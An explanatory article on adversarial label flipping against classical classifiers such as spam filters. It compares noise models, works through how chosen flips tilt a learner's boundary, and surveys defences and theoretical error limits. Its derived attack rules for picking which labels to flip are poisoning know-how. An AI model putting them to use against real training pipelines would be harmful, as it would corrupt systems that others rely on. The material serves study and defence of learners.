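# Adversarial label corruption: why attackers may target easy examples, and how the choice of what to label can protect a learner

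## Labels, boundaries and the kinds of corruption

Adversarial label corruption is the deliberate mislabelling of a machine-learning system's training examples. A supervised learner fits a rule that reproduces the answers (labels) paired with its inputs, so anyone who controls some of the labels can influence the rule. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes label corruption as a form of data poisoning in which the attacker changes the labels of selected training samples but not the inputs. A label flip is one such change.

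Spam filtering is a useful running example because the public supplies the labels. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) describe how users of services such as Yahoo Mail and Gmail mark messages as spam or not spam, and how the filter trains on those marks. Spammers have accounts too, and Bursztein (2018) reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced groups of them regularly mark masses of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

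### The filter as a linear classifier

A classifier assigns each input to a class, here spam (+1) or good mail (−1). A program first turns each message into a list of numbers x, such as counts of certain words and links. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and takes the sign of the total, so h(x) = sign(w·x), where w is the list of weights. The decision boundary is the set of messages for which w·x = 0, which is a line when each message has two numbers and a plane when it has three.

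If w has length 1, then |w·x| is the distance of a message from the boundary. Multiplying w·x by the label y gives the margin, a signed distance that is positive when the message lies on the side that matches its label. A blatant scam at distance 4 from the boundary has margin +4 when it is labelled spam, and a false "not spam" report changes its margin to −4.

The true boundary is that of w*, the classifier that the uncorrupted labels follow. The learner never has direct access to this boundary, only to the boundary of its current classifier w, which it adjusts by training.

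Training means searching for the weights with the smallest total loss, where the loss is a penalty on each training example. The 0–1 loss charges 1 for a mistake and nothing otherwise, and a counting learner minimises it. That search is computationally intractable (NP-hard) when some labels are wrong, as Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, note, so practical learners minimise a convex loss as a stand-in. With m for y(w·x), the common ones are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the squared loss, (1 − m)². (During training the length of w can vary, so m is the margin times that length. The table keeps the length at 1.)

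| Spam message after a flip to "good" | m | 0–1 loss | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borderline, distance 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 2.25 |
| Blatant, distance 4 | −4 | 1 | 5 | 4.02 | 25 |

A learner that counts errors penalizes both flips equally. Under the hinge loss, the penalty for the flip on the blatant message is more than three times the penalty for the flip on the borderline one, and under the squared loss it is eleven times as large. This difference is why one might suspect that attackers should target easy examples. A convex loss penalizes the most absurd label most heavily, and the learner can reduce that penalty only by moving its boundary toward the mislabeled example. How far the boundary moves depends on the rest of the data.

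### Passive and active learning

A filter that trains on whatever reports come in is a passive learner because it does not choose which messages are labelled. In active learning, as Awasthi and colleagues describe it, the algorithm selects examples from an unlabelled pool and requests their labels, aiming for low error with few requests. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, study a streaming version in which messages arrive one at a time. The filter either marks a message as spam without requesting a label, or passes it to the inbox or an expert and receives a label.

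Many active learners request most of their labels from a band, the region {x : |w·x| < b} within distance b of the current boundary. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds and shrinks the band exponentially with each round. The classifiers still under consideration make few errors outside the band, so labels from there would add little information.

Choosing which labels to request can protect a learner from label corruption, because a flipped label that it never requests cannot mislead it. If the attacker flips only the labels of blatant messages and the learner asks only about borderline ones, the attack has no effect.

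### Three senses of "easy"

That argument holds only to the extent that the easy examples the attacker targets are the ones the learner skips, and "easy" has at least three meanings. Here an easy example is one far from the true boundary and on the correct side of it. Much experimental work instead defines easiness by the current model's confidence, which for a linear classifier means distance from the learner's own boundary. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* that even when every example is at least some minimum distance from the true boundary, some can lie arbitrarily close to the learner's current one.

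Querying near the current boundary keeps easy examples out only once that boundary is roughly right. Suppose each message has two numbers, the true weights are (1, 0) and the learner's current weights are (0.6, 0.8). The message (0.8, −0.6) is easy because it is 0.8 away from the true boundary, but it lies exactly on the current one, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The message (0, 1) is exactly on the true boundary, yet the current model puts it 0.8 away and classifies it with confidence. A learner that queries the band around its current boundary would therefore request a label for the first message and skip the second.

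The third sense is agreement among human labellers. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studies messages that different users could reasonably call either spam or good, and concludes that even an optimal filter will do badly on them unless it takes account of who is reading. A model can classify a shop's newsletter as clear advertising while its readers are evenly divided over whether it is spam. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) used 80,476 messages, each with two labels drawn at random from those that web volunteers had given it. The two labels conflicted on 8,113 messages, about 10%. Some of those conflicts must be careless clicks on obvious mail, so disagreement is an imperfect guide to distance from any boundary.

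### Corruption models

Learning theorists' models of wrong labels differ mainly in who picks the corrupted examples. To compare them, suppose there are 10,000 reported messages, 400 of them blatant pill advertisements, and the corruption rate η is 5%. The attacker wants the filter to let pill advertisements through.

With **random flips**, each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half, and no attacker chooses which labels flip. About 20 of the 400 pill advertisements end up marked "good".

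With **class-dependent flips**, spam labels flip at one rate and good-mail labels at another, but chance still picks the individual messages. Cormack and Kołcz's volunteers behaved somewhat like this. Measured against careful reference labels, they called 3,596 of 34,208 good messages spam (10.5%) and 1,939 of 46,268 spam messages good (4.2%).

Under **Massart noise**, the flip probability η(x) may differ from message to message but never exceeds a cap η below one half. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) gives an equivalent description in which an adversary gets control of each label with probability η, and the label is otherwise correct. Chance determines which labels the adversary controls, and the adversary decides only whether to flip them. Because the cap is below one half, the correct label is still the more likely one for every message.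 Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that Massart noise can only lower the flip rate below the uniform η, so the labels carry at least as much information as under random flips, yet designing algorithms is harder because the errors are no longer evenly distributed.

**Adversarial label noise** removes the per-message cap and limits only the total. In Awasthi and colleagues' version, the attacker decides which messages will carry wrong labels before any examples arrive. The overall probability of a wrong label can be at most η, and the messages themselves don't change. Theorists treat the closely related agnostic model in much the same way. The attacker can now concentrate the wrong labels on one kind of message. Pill advertisements are 4% of the mail, so the attacker can label all 400 "good" and still have about 100 flips left. A stronger variant, nasty classification noise, lets the attacker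 see the sample before choosing which labels to flip. This fits an attacker who gets hold of a finished training set and edits the label column. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) pairs nasty classification noise with the agnostic model, in which the attacker can't see the sample.

Under **malicious noise**, a coin with probability η of heads is flipped for each example. If it lands heads, the attacker can replace the whole example, both message and label, with anything. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard definition, in which the attacker knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.

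Under **nasty noise**, the attacker inspects the entire clean sample, then picks which examples to replace and what to replace them with. Blanc and colleagues require only that the number of replacements follow the same binomial distribution as under malicious noise, so it averages ηn in a sample of n. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) assumes the attacker also knows the target classifier, the data distribution and the learning algorithm.

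| Model (η = 5%, as rate, cap or total) | Who picks the corrupted examples | Pill advertisements marked "good" | Pill advertisements marked "spam" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | Chance, evenly | about 20 | about 380 |
| Class-dependent flips | Chance, at a rate set by the class | at most about 20 | at least about 380 |
| Massart noise | Chance; the attacker may decline | at most about 20 | at least about 380 |
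| Adversarial label noise | The attacker, within a total | 400 | 0 |
| Malicious noise | Chance; the attacker writes the replacement | about 500 | about 380 |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | about 500 | 0 |

In the last rows, coin flips under malicious noise give the attacker about 500 examples, of which only about 20 are pill advertisements. The attacker turns all 500 into pill advertisements marked "good", but the other 380 original pill advertisements keep their correct label. A nasty attacker flips the labels of all 400 originals and turns another 100 messages into mislabelled copies, so no correctly labelled pill advertisement remains.

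These types of noise therefore cannot all be ranked by power. Under malicious noise, an attacker can add bad examples but cannot remove chosen good ones, while under adversarial label noise, the attacker can spoil every good label of a given kind but cannot add messages. Nasty noise includes both. For the question of easy examples, the main difference is between Massart noise and adversarial label noise, because only the latter lets the attacker concentrate all the errors in one region.

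### Biased labellers

Most wrong labels come from people who don't intend an attack. Cormack and Kołcz cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people explicitly asked to classify mail. Many of these errors follow a pattern. A user who presses "spam" to get rid of a newsletter she once signed up for will probably do the same with the next one.

Labelling errors can be damaging even when nobody intends harm. Cormack and Kołcz report that, in earlier work by Sculley and Cormack, natural labelling errors hurt spam filters more than synthetic ones did, and a method that coped well with synthetic noise gave mediocre results on natural noise. Biased labelling fits the class-dependent or Massart models as long as every message is more likely to get the correct label than the wrong one. If most readers mislabel a certain kind of message, only the models with a total budget cover the errors.

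Unlike a biased labeller, an attacker can respond to the learner. A biased labeller makes the same mistakes whichever loss the filter minimises and whichever messages it selects for labelling, so an operator can measure the pattern and correct for it. An attacker can change the pattern once the correction is in place, so a correction fitted to past bias guarantees nothing against an attacker. A guarantee that holds against every attacker with a given budget also covers biased labellers whose errors stay within that budget, because an attacker could make the same errors.

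### Budget, knowledge and timing

Three facts about an attacker determine most of the results on label corruption. The first is the budget, which is the number or fraction of labels the attacker may change. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) expresses the budget through a cost function. Flipping a label has a cost of 1/η, altering the message has infinite cost, and the average cost per example may not exceed 1. At η = 5%, each flip has a cost of 20, so the attacker can flip up to 500 labels in 10,000 reports.

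An attacker can do harm by corrupting only a small share of the training data. Nelson, Joseph and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Their attack planted messages, so it is closer to malicious noise than to label flipping. Operators can try to limit how much data an attacker corrupts. Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples any one user contributes, and Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor built a filter that relies on reports from users with a good reporting record.

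An attacker's knowledge ranges from none to everything the nasty attacker has. An attacker who knows the loss can tell whether a blatant message is a better target than a borderline one, and one who knows the query rule can tell which labels the learner will read. Knowing the exact sample gives a more limited advantage. Blanc and Valiant proved that any algorithm that withstands an attacker who must commit before the sample exists can be made to withstand one who sees it first, by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. In their bound, however, the size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size.

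Timing matters only when the learner chooses its queries. If the attacker corrupts labels beforehand, the learner may avoid the bad ones by querying other examples. If the attacker waits to see each query before answering it, the learner can't avoid him by changing its queries. Chen and colleagues study a middle case, in which the attacker decides each round's corruption before the message arrives. Even early corruption is dangerous when the queries are predictable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes an attacker who makes the learner's first ηm queries, out of m examples, all land on corrupted data. In the spam example, that is the first 500 requests. Chen and colleagues explain why such a start can be worse for an active learner than for a passive one. If the number of corruptions grows more slowly than the data, a passive learner's errors fade as correct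 labels accumulate, but an active learner that has become confident in a wrong boundary keeps using it to choose what data to collect, and may never recover even after the attacker has stopped.

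## Exact calculation: how far one wrong label moves a classifier

With six points, we can calculate by hand the effect of flipping a label far from the decision boundary and of flipping one near it. The inputs are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the correct label of each is its sign. Because each input is a single number, the decision boundary is a threshold, and the true threshold is 0. The learner fits a line a + bx to the labels by least squares, which minimizes the squared loss, and predicts the sign of the line, so its threshold is −a/b.

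The inputs sum to 0 and their squares sum to 28, so least squares gives a = (sum of the labels)/6 and b = (sum of label × input)/28. With correct labels, the numerators are 0 and 12, and the threshold is 0. Flipping the label of 3 changes the numerators to −2 and 6, so a = −1/3 and b = 6/28. The threshold moves to 14/9, about 1.56, and the learner misclassifies the point 1. Flipping only the label of 1 gives numerators of −2 and 10. The threshold then moves to 14/15, about 0.93, which is just below 1, so the learner still classifies all six points correctly.

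Both flips lower the intercept a by the same amount, 1/3, but the one that flattens the line more moves the zero crossing farther out. Flipping a balanced pair of labels leaves the intercept at 0 and reduces only the slope. Flipping 2 and −2 cuts the slope to a third of its original value, but the threshold stays at 0 and no prediction changes. Flipping 3 and −3 brings the slope to exactly 0, so the learner can no longer predict anything.

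### The same six points under other losses

With a counting learner, the order reverses and only the flip at 1 does damage. After the flip at 3, any threshold between −1 and 1 makes one mistake and every other threshold makes at least two, so moving the threshold away from 0 gains nothing. After the flip at 1, a threshold between 1 and 2 makes no mistakes, while the true boundary makes one. The learner therefore moves its threshold past 1 and misclassifies that point.

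Not all convex losses behave like least squares here. The table gives the threshold each learner reaches with no penalty on the size of the weights. For the last column, the two outer inputs are −10 and 10 instead of −3 and 3.

| Learner | Flip at 3 | Flip at 1 | Outer inputs at ±10, flip at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 1.56 | 0.93 | 11.7 |
| Logistic loss | 1.63 | tends to 1.5 | 10.8 |
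| Hinge loss | 0.5 | between 1 and 2 | none: it calls every input negative |
| Counting learner | between −1 and 1 | between 1 and 2 | between −1 and 1 |

Under the logistic loss, both flips make the learner misclassify the point 1, while under the hinge loss only the near flip does. The near flip has this effect under both losses because it leaves labels that a threshold can still fit perfectly, and both losses favour a perfect fit. The logistic loss then has no minimum. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) explains that scaling up the weights of a perfect separator keeps lowering the loss. Gradient descent meanwhile moves the threshold towards the midpoint of the gap. A threshold can still fit the labels after the near flip because this example has so few points. In a large data set, correctly labelled neighbours surround a flipped point near the boundary, and no threshold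 fits them all.

The last column shows that once the flipped example is far enough out, all three convex learners put every positive example on the negative side. One wrong label in six is enough to cause this. For the hinge loss, it begins when the outer inputs pass ±4. The counting learner's result is the same at 10 as at 3.

### Why a distant flip keeps its pull

Learners usually minimise these losses by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights w in small steps. Each example adds a term −ℓ′(m)·y·x to the step, where ℓ is the loss, ℓ′ its slope and m = y(w·x). The size of that term, which is the example's pull on the weights, equals the steepness of the loss at m times the length of x.

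Because the loss is convex, its slope can't become gentler as m falls, so an example far on the wrong side has a slope at least as steep as one at the boundary. Lee and Barber (2022), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, write the same property as a condition that the loss at distance t on the wrong side must exceed the loss at the boundary by at least γt, with γ = 1 for the hinge loss and ½ for the logistic. The length of the input then multiplies a slope that is no smaller than it was at the boundary.

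We return to the borderline spam message at distance 0.5 and the blatant one at distance 4, both flipped to "good", and assume for simplicity that each input points straight away from the boundary, so its length equals its distance. Their pulls are then 0.5 and 4 under the hinge loss, 0.31 and 3.93 under the logistic loss, and 1.5 and 40 under the squared loss.

*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a bounded loss, a smoothed version of the 0–1 loss given by 1/(1 + e^(m/σ)), which rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. Its slope at distance d is at most e^(−d/σ)/σ, and this exponential decay more than offsets any growth in the length of the input. With σ = 1, the pull of the two spam messages is 0.12 and 0.07, and the pull of one at distance 10 would be less than 0.001.

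That protection has two drawbacks. A smaller σ makes the learner rely more on examples close to its current boundary, and Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that these may all have wrong labels, so they choose a σ that is not too small. A bounded loss is also non-convex, which generally makes its minimum harder to find.

### A learner that takes averages

For a continuous data set, the simplest case is the averaging learner, whose weight vector is the mean of label times input, w = E[yx]. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that this learner minimises the loss 1 − m, a hinge loss without the floor at zero, when a limit or penalty keeps the weights bounded, and that it gives the same classifier as a hinge-loss learner with a strong enough penalty on its weights. It also matches least squares if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread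 in all directions. Results for the averaging learner therefore apply to some familiar methods, but not all.

Its gradient does not depend on the current weights, as Long and Servedio note. Every example therefore moves the weights in proportion to the length of its input at every step, whether or not the learner already classifies it correctly. This can cause errors even without an attacker. Long and Servedio construct a data set in which every label is correct and positive. With their parameter set to 0.05, a quarter of the data sits at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 0.999) and half at (0.05, −0.1). The classifier with weights (1, 0) gets everything right. The third group is twice as common as either of the others, but its inputs are so much shorter that it affects the average less. Averaging the inputs gives weights of about (0.288, 0.200), which misclassify the third group, half of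 the data.

Now suppose each input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and its label is the sign of x1. The true boundary is the line x1 = 0, so an example's distance from it is |x1|. With unlimited data, the averaging learner arrives at w = (0.798, 0), where 0.798 is the mean distance, √(2/π). We call the first component of w the signal.

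A flip replaces yx by −yx and so removes twice the example's distance from the sum. If the attacker flips 10% of the labels, the signal that remains is 0.798 − 0.2 × (mean distance of the flipped examples):

- The farthest 10% lie 2.063 away on average, and flipping them leaves a signal of 0.385.
- A random 10% lie 0.798 away, which leaves 0.638.
- The nearest 10% lie only 0.063 away, which leaves 0.785.

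Per label, the far flips remove about 33 times as much signal as the near ones. To cancel the signal completely, an attacker must flip 50% of the labels if he picks them at random, 76.1% if he starts with the nearest, and only 23.9% if he starts with the farthest. If he flips more than that, the weights change sign and the learner gets nearly everything wrong. An attacker who can also create the inputs needs even fewer examples, because he can place them as far out as he likes. Awasthi and colleagues describe such an attack on the hinge loss, with all the noise directly opposite the target vector.

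### Shrinking is not turning

Based on these figures, the attacker should apparently choose the examples farthest from the boundary. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), which proposes a way to correct suspicious labels, likewise starts from the expectation that aggressive attackers will flip points far from the boundary to have the most impact.

But a classifier predicts the sign of w·x, which doesn't depend on the length of w. On each side of the boundary, the farthest 10% of points are as likely to have positive x2 as negative, so their effects on the second weight cancel. The learner ends with w = (0.385, 0) instead of (0.798, 0). Both give the boundary x1 = 0, so with unlimited data the attack causes no errors until the signal reaches zero. The paired flips at 2 and −2 in the six-point example had the same effect.

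A weaker signal matters when data are limited, because random variation in the sample then turns the boundary further. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with 101 inputs each, and only the first input determines the label. The averages for the other 100 inputs should be zero but have a combined length of about √(100/1,000) = 0.316. This turns the boundary by about 22 degrees when the signal is 0.798, as with clean labels, and by about 39 degrees when it is 0.385, as after far flips. On data that look the same in every direction, a boundary through the origin that is off by θ degrees misclassifies a fraction θ/180 of the examples. The learner's error is therefore about 12% with clean labels or near flips, 15% after random flips and 22% after far flips.

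Shrinkage can help some other learners. Lee and Barber show that random label flips act on a convex loss like an added penalty on the size of the weights, and that flipping a small fraction of labels can improve a classifier trained on limited data, for instance when the two classes are perfectly separable. Random flips don't help the averaging learner, because they shrink its signal without changing its sampling variation.

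To cause errors on unlimited data, the attacker has to unbalance the flips. Suppose he flips the 10% of examples with the most negative y·x2, which are positives far down the boundary line and negatives far up it. The label is independent of x2, so this choice does not depend on distance from the boundary, and the signal falls to 0.638, the same as under random flips. But the second weight rises from zero to 0.351, so the boundary turns by 28.8 degrees and the learner misclassifies 16% of examples.

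Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same kind of imbalance in their counterexample to convex losses. They flip the labels of points far from the origin, which are not necessarily far from the boundary, and leave part of that outer region unchanged. Flipping the whole region would have left the averaging learner's boundary where it was, by symmetry. Because the flips are lopsided, no convex loss of the usual increasing kind reaches its minimum close to the true boundary.

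### Which labels the attacker should flip

The ideal choice combines the two effects. Each example has a distance p = y·x1 from the true boundary and a displacement s = −y·x2 along it. Flipping the label of an example with positive s turns the boundary the way the attacker wants. If the learner's current weights are (w1, w2), the tilt of its boundary satisfies tan(tilt) = w2/w1.

Flipping one more label out of n lowers w1 by 2p/n and raises w2 by 2s/n. To first order, tan(tilt) then grows by

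(2/(n·w1)) × (s + tan(tilt) × p).

The factor in front is the same for every example, so the attacker should rank examples by s + tan(tilt) × p, where s is an example's displacement along the boundary and p is its distance from the boundary. The tilt in this formula is the one the finished attack produces, because if an unflipped example outranked a flipped one at that tilt, swapping the two would turn the boundary further. To find this tilt, the attacker guesses a value, picks the top-ranked examples, computes the tilt that results and repeats until the guessed and computed tilts agree.

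Distance therefore raises the score, but how much depends on how far the boundary has already turned. At the true boundary, the tangent of the tilt is zero and only displacement counts. At a tilt of 30 degrees, a borderline message with distance 0.2 and displacement 1.8 scores 1.92, while a blatant one with distance 3 and no displacement scores 1.73. At 60 degrees, the blatant message scores higher, at 5.20 compared with 2.15.

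| Labels flipped on the Gaussian data | Signal w1 | Second weight w2 | Tilt | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.798 | 0 | 0° | 0% |
| Farthest 10% | 0.385 | 0 | 0° | 0% |
| Top 10% by displacement | 0.638 | 0.351 | 28.8° | 16.0% |
| Top 10% by the combined ranking | 0.553 | 0.325 | 30.5° | 16.9% |
| Top 20% by displacement | 0.479 | 0.560 | 49.5° | 27.5% |
| Top 20% by the combined ranking | about 0.18 | about 0.34 | about 62° | about 34% |

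Taking distance into account adds less than one percentage point of error with a budget of 10%, but between six and seven points with a budget of 20%. The increase is larger at 20% because the signal is then so weak that each further loss turns the boundary considerably.

The same rule applies to the six-point example if we treat the intercept as the weight on a second input that always equals 1. All three positive examples have the same displacement in that input, so distance alone determines which flip has the largest effect, and it is the one at 3. One-dimensional pictures therefore make distance look more important than it is.

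Multiplying an example's score by the cosine of the tilt gives its displacement along the tilted boundary, so ranking by score leads the attacker to flip the examples that lie farthest out along the boundary he is trying to produce. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) uses a related criterion against learners that train in rounds. In each round, the attacker picks labels that leave the training gradient poorly aligned with a reference direction. In the targeted version, he steers the model towards weights he chose in advance.

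### Random tolerance and chosen flips

These results are consistent with the averaging learner's reputation for coping with noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that random flips at rate η only multiply its weights by 1 − 2η, which leaves every prediction unchanged. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) gives the general formula for least squares, in which each example's contribution is multiplied by its own factor, 1 − 2η(x). When η is the same everywhere, this factor comes out of the average and doesn't affect predictions. An attacker sets η(x) to 1 on the examples he chooses and 0 elsewhere, so the factors are −1 and 1 and there is no common factor to take out.

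A loss tolerates random label flips if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that this condition is sufficient and notes that the standard convex losses fail it. The averaging learner's loss, 1 − m, meets the condition, and so does the bounded loss of Diakonikolas and colleagues. But the pull of a flipped label on a distant point grows without limit under the averaging learner's loss and is almost zero under the bounded loss. A guarantee against random flips is therefore no evidence of how a loss handles flips that an attacker chooses.

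The counting learner also meets the condition, and on the Gaussian data a displacement attack with a 10% budget does not move it off the true boundary. Turning the boundary changes predictions only in the wedge between its old and new positions. Along every ray from the origin into that wedge, correct labels outnumber flipped ones by at least 56 to 44, so any turn would add mistakes. The boundary would begin to move at a budget of about 12%.

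Against this learner, the attacker should work close to the true boundary. He takes a wedge of just under 36 degrees beside it, together with the wedge's mirror image through the origin, and flips slightly more than half of the labels inside, spread evenly. The two wedges hold about 20% of the data, so he again flips 10% of all labels. Turning the boundary through the whole wedge then gives slightly fewer mistakes on the corrupted labels than leaving it in place, so the counting learner ends up with an error close to 20%. The flipped examples lie 0.38 from the true boundary on average, less than half the mean distance for all the data. The same flips turn the averaging learner's boundary by only about 18 degrees, which gives an error of about 10%.

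No attack on the counting learner can do much better than that. The true boundary disagrees with 10% of the labels after corruption, and the learner's choice disagrees with no more than that, so the two can disagree with each other on at most 20% of the examples. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) cites the same factor, twice the flipped fraction, as a lower bound on the error that adversarial label noise can force. At a 10% budget, the counting learner's worst case is slightly higher than the averaging learner's 16.9%. At 1%, the averaging learner's worst case is higher, because the displacement attack alone causes 2.2% error, while the counting learner's error can be at most 2%.

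## Proofs for passive learning: what an attacker gains by choosing the examples

On the Gaussian data, an attacker with a 10% budget could force an error of almost 20% on the counting learner. This factor of two comes from a short argument about two classifiers that the attacker makes look equally good. The argument does not depend on Gaussian data or linear classifiers, and it also sets limits for every other learner.

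### Two classifiers that fit equally well

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reported messages are identical copies of one newsletter. Filter A treats the newsletter as spam and filter B treats it as good mail, but they agree on every other message. One of the filters is correct, and the attacker may flip 5% of the 10,000 labels, which is 500.

1. If A is correct, all 1,000 copies start out marked "spam", and the attacker changes 500 of them to "good".
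2. If B is correct, all 1,000 start out marked "good", and he changes 500 of them to "spam".
3. The learner receives the same data in both cases, with 500 copies under each label. More computing time doesn't help, and neither do more reports if the attacker treats them the same way.
4. A deterministic filter gives identical messages the same label. Whichever label it settles on, in one of the two cases it is wrong about all 1,000 copies, which is an error of 10%.

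The attacker needs two classifiers, A and B, that disagree on a fraction 2η of the data. He flips half of the labels there, so the learner can't tell which classifier is correct. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that the resulting error depends heavily on whether the disputed inputs are identical. Suppose A and B disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 messages, and those 1,000 are copies of one message. A deterministic filter must give every copy the same label, so it could get all 1,000 wrong, an error of 10%. A filter that chooses a label at random for each copy gets about 500 wrong whichever classifier is correct, an error of 5%. If the 1,000 messages all differed, a deterministic filter could do about as well by following A on half of them and B on the rest. The argument therefore forces an error of η on every learner, and 2η on deterministic classifiers when one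 repeated input accounts for the whole disagreement.

By contrast, one flip beyond half is enough to make a counting learner rank B above A without hedging, even if all the messages differ.

Two linear classifiers disagree only on the examples between their boundaries. A flip anywhere else adds one mistake to both classifiers and doesn't change the comparison between them, which is why the counting learner in the six-point example ignored the flip at 3. The efficient flips against this learner are therefore close to the true boundary, and they get closer as the budget shrinks. On the Gaussian data, the wedge between the boundaries has an angle of 360η degrees, so the flipped examples' average distance from the true boundary falls from 0.38 to 0.04 when the budget is cut from 10% to 1%.

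### The limits for malicious and nasty noise

Under malicious noise, the attacker can't choose to corrupt the correct labels on the newsletter, so he has to outnumber them with wrong ones. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, noise at rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η).

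The proof gives the learner separate streams of positive and negative examples and bounds the error on each. For a target error of 10%, suppose genuine spam is 90% pill advertisements and 10% a pharmacy newsletter, while a shop newsletter makes up 10% of good mail. The attacker controls 100 of 1,100 spam reports and fills them all with the shop newsletter, so the learner sees 900 pill advertisements and 100 copies of each newsletter. If the shop newsletter were spam and the pharmacy newsletter were good mail, he would plant the pharmacy newsletter instead, and the reports would look the same. In the stream of good mail, he plants the pharmacy newsletter. To keep its error below 10% on both classes, a filter must classify both newsletters correctly, but the learner cannot tell from the data which one is spam. The attacker achieves this by controlling 100/1,100 of the examples in each stream,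 or 0.1/1.1.

It is easy to associate this limit with the wrong kind of noise. Kearns and Li contrast it with random label flips, for which Angluin and Laird had found efficient algorithms that tolerate any rate below one half for some classes of logical formulas. The expression ε/(1 + ε) also appears in Kearns and Li's paper for random flips, but only for learners that see examples of a single class. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) credits Kearns and Li with an attacker who inspects the clean sample and then replaces a fraction of it, which is nasty noise. Kearns and Li mention such an attacker in passing as a stronger variant, but the attacker in their definition controls only a random subset of the examples.

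In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η under this noise for any non-trivial class of classifiers. Any error above 2η can be achieved with a polynomial number of examples if the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Blanc notes that the 2η limit holds for deterministic classifiers.

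An attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt does about twice the damage, because each flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. With 500 corruptions in 10,000 reports, a malicious attacker can produce about as many wrong labels as correct ones for a newsletter that makes up 5.3% of the mail, since about 500 correctly labeled copies remain alongside his 500 mislabeled ones. An attacker who picks his targets can do the same to a newsletter that makes up 10%.

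Blanc also worked out the best error that randomised classifiers can guarantee:

| Attacker, with η = 5% | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips labels of his choice | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 5.3% | half of that, 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, any data distribution | 2η = 10% | 1.5η = 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, known data distribution | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |

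Being able to rewrite messages as well as labels gives the attacker an extra advantage only if the classifier is randomised and the learner doesn't know what mail normally looks like. A trusted sample of unlabelled messages gives the learner enough of that knowledge, because it can compare the sample with the reports and detect that some kinds of message have become too common. Most of these algorithms rely on a subroutine that solves the counting learner's problem, which is intractable for linear classifiers.

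### Whether the choice matters more when computing time is limited

The factor of two does not account for computing time. Blanc and colleagues asked whether choosing the examples gives an attacker a larger advantage against efficient learners, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

If a learner has to work for every data distribution, an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt (nasty noise) cannot prevent efficient learning that is possible when the corrupted examples are picked at random (malicious noise). Suppose an efficient algorithm learns a class of classifiers to error ε under malicious noise at rate η. Then an efficient algorithm also learns the class under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of at most 1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η). The proof relies on no unproven assumption. For η = 5% and ε = 5.3%, the bound is about 10.1%, almost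 exactly the limit for deterministic classifiers.

The two terms cover the learner's errors on the genuine messages that a nasty attacker leaves and on those he removes. The messages he leaves still follow a distribution, though not the original one, and his replacements amount to malicious noise. A learner that works for every distribution therefore has error ε on the genuine messages that remain. At worst, it is wrong about all the removed messages, which made up a share η of the original mail.

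That reasoning fails when the algorithm needs to succeed on only one known distribution, since the attacker can move the data away from it. In this setting, Blanc and colleagues show that for every number r, however large, there is a class of functions that an efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

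The learner's advantage under malicious noise comes from contradictions. If the same input appears with both labels, the attacker must have supplied at least one of the two examples, which gives the learner some information about the attack. A nasty attacker can prevent the contradiction by deleting the genuine example.

The functions in this proof are artificial, built from cryptographic parts to produce the gap. Linear classifiers show no sign of such a gap on the distributions theorists usually study. Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, lists efficient algorithms that tolerate malicious noise at a rate proportional to ε on log-concave data, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. Later work achieved a tolerance of the same order for nasty noise.

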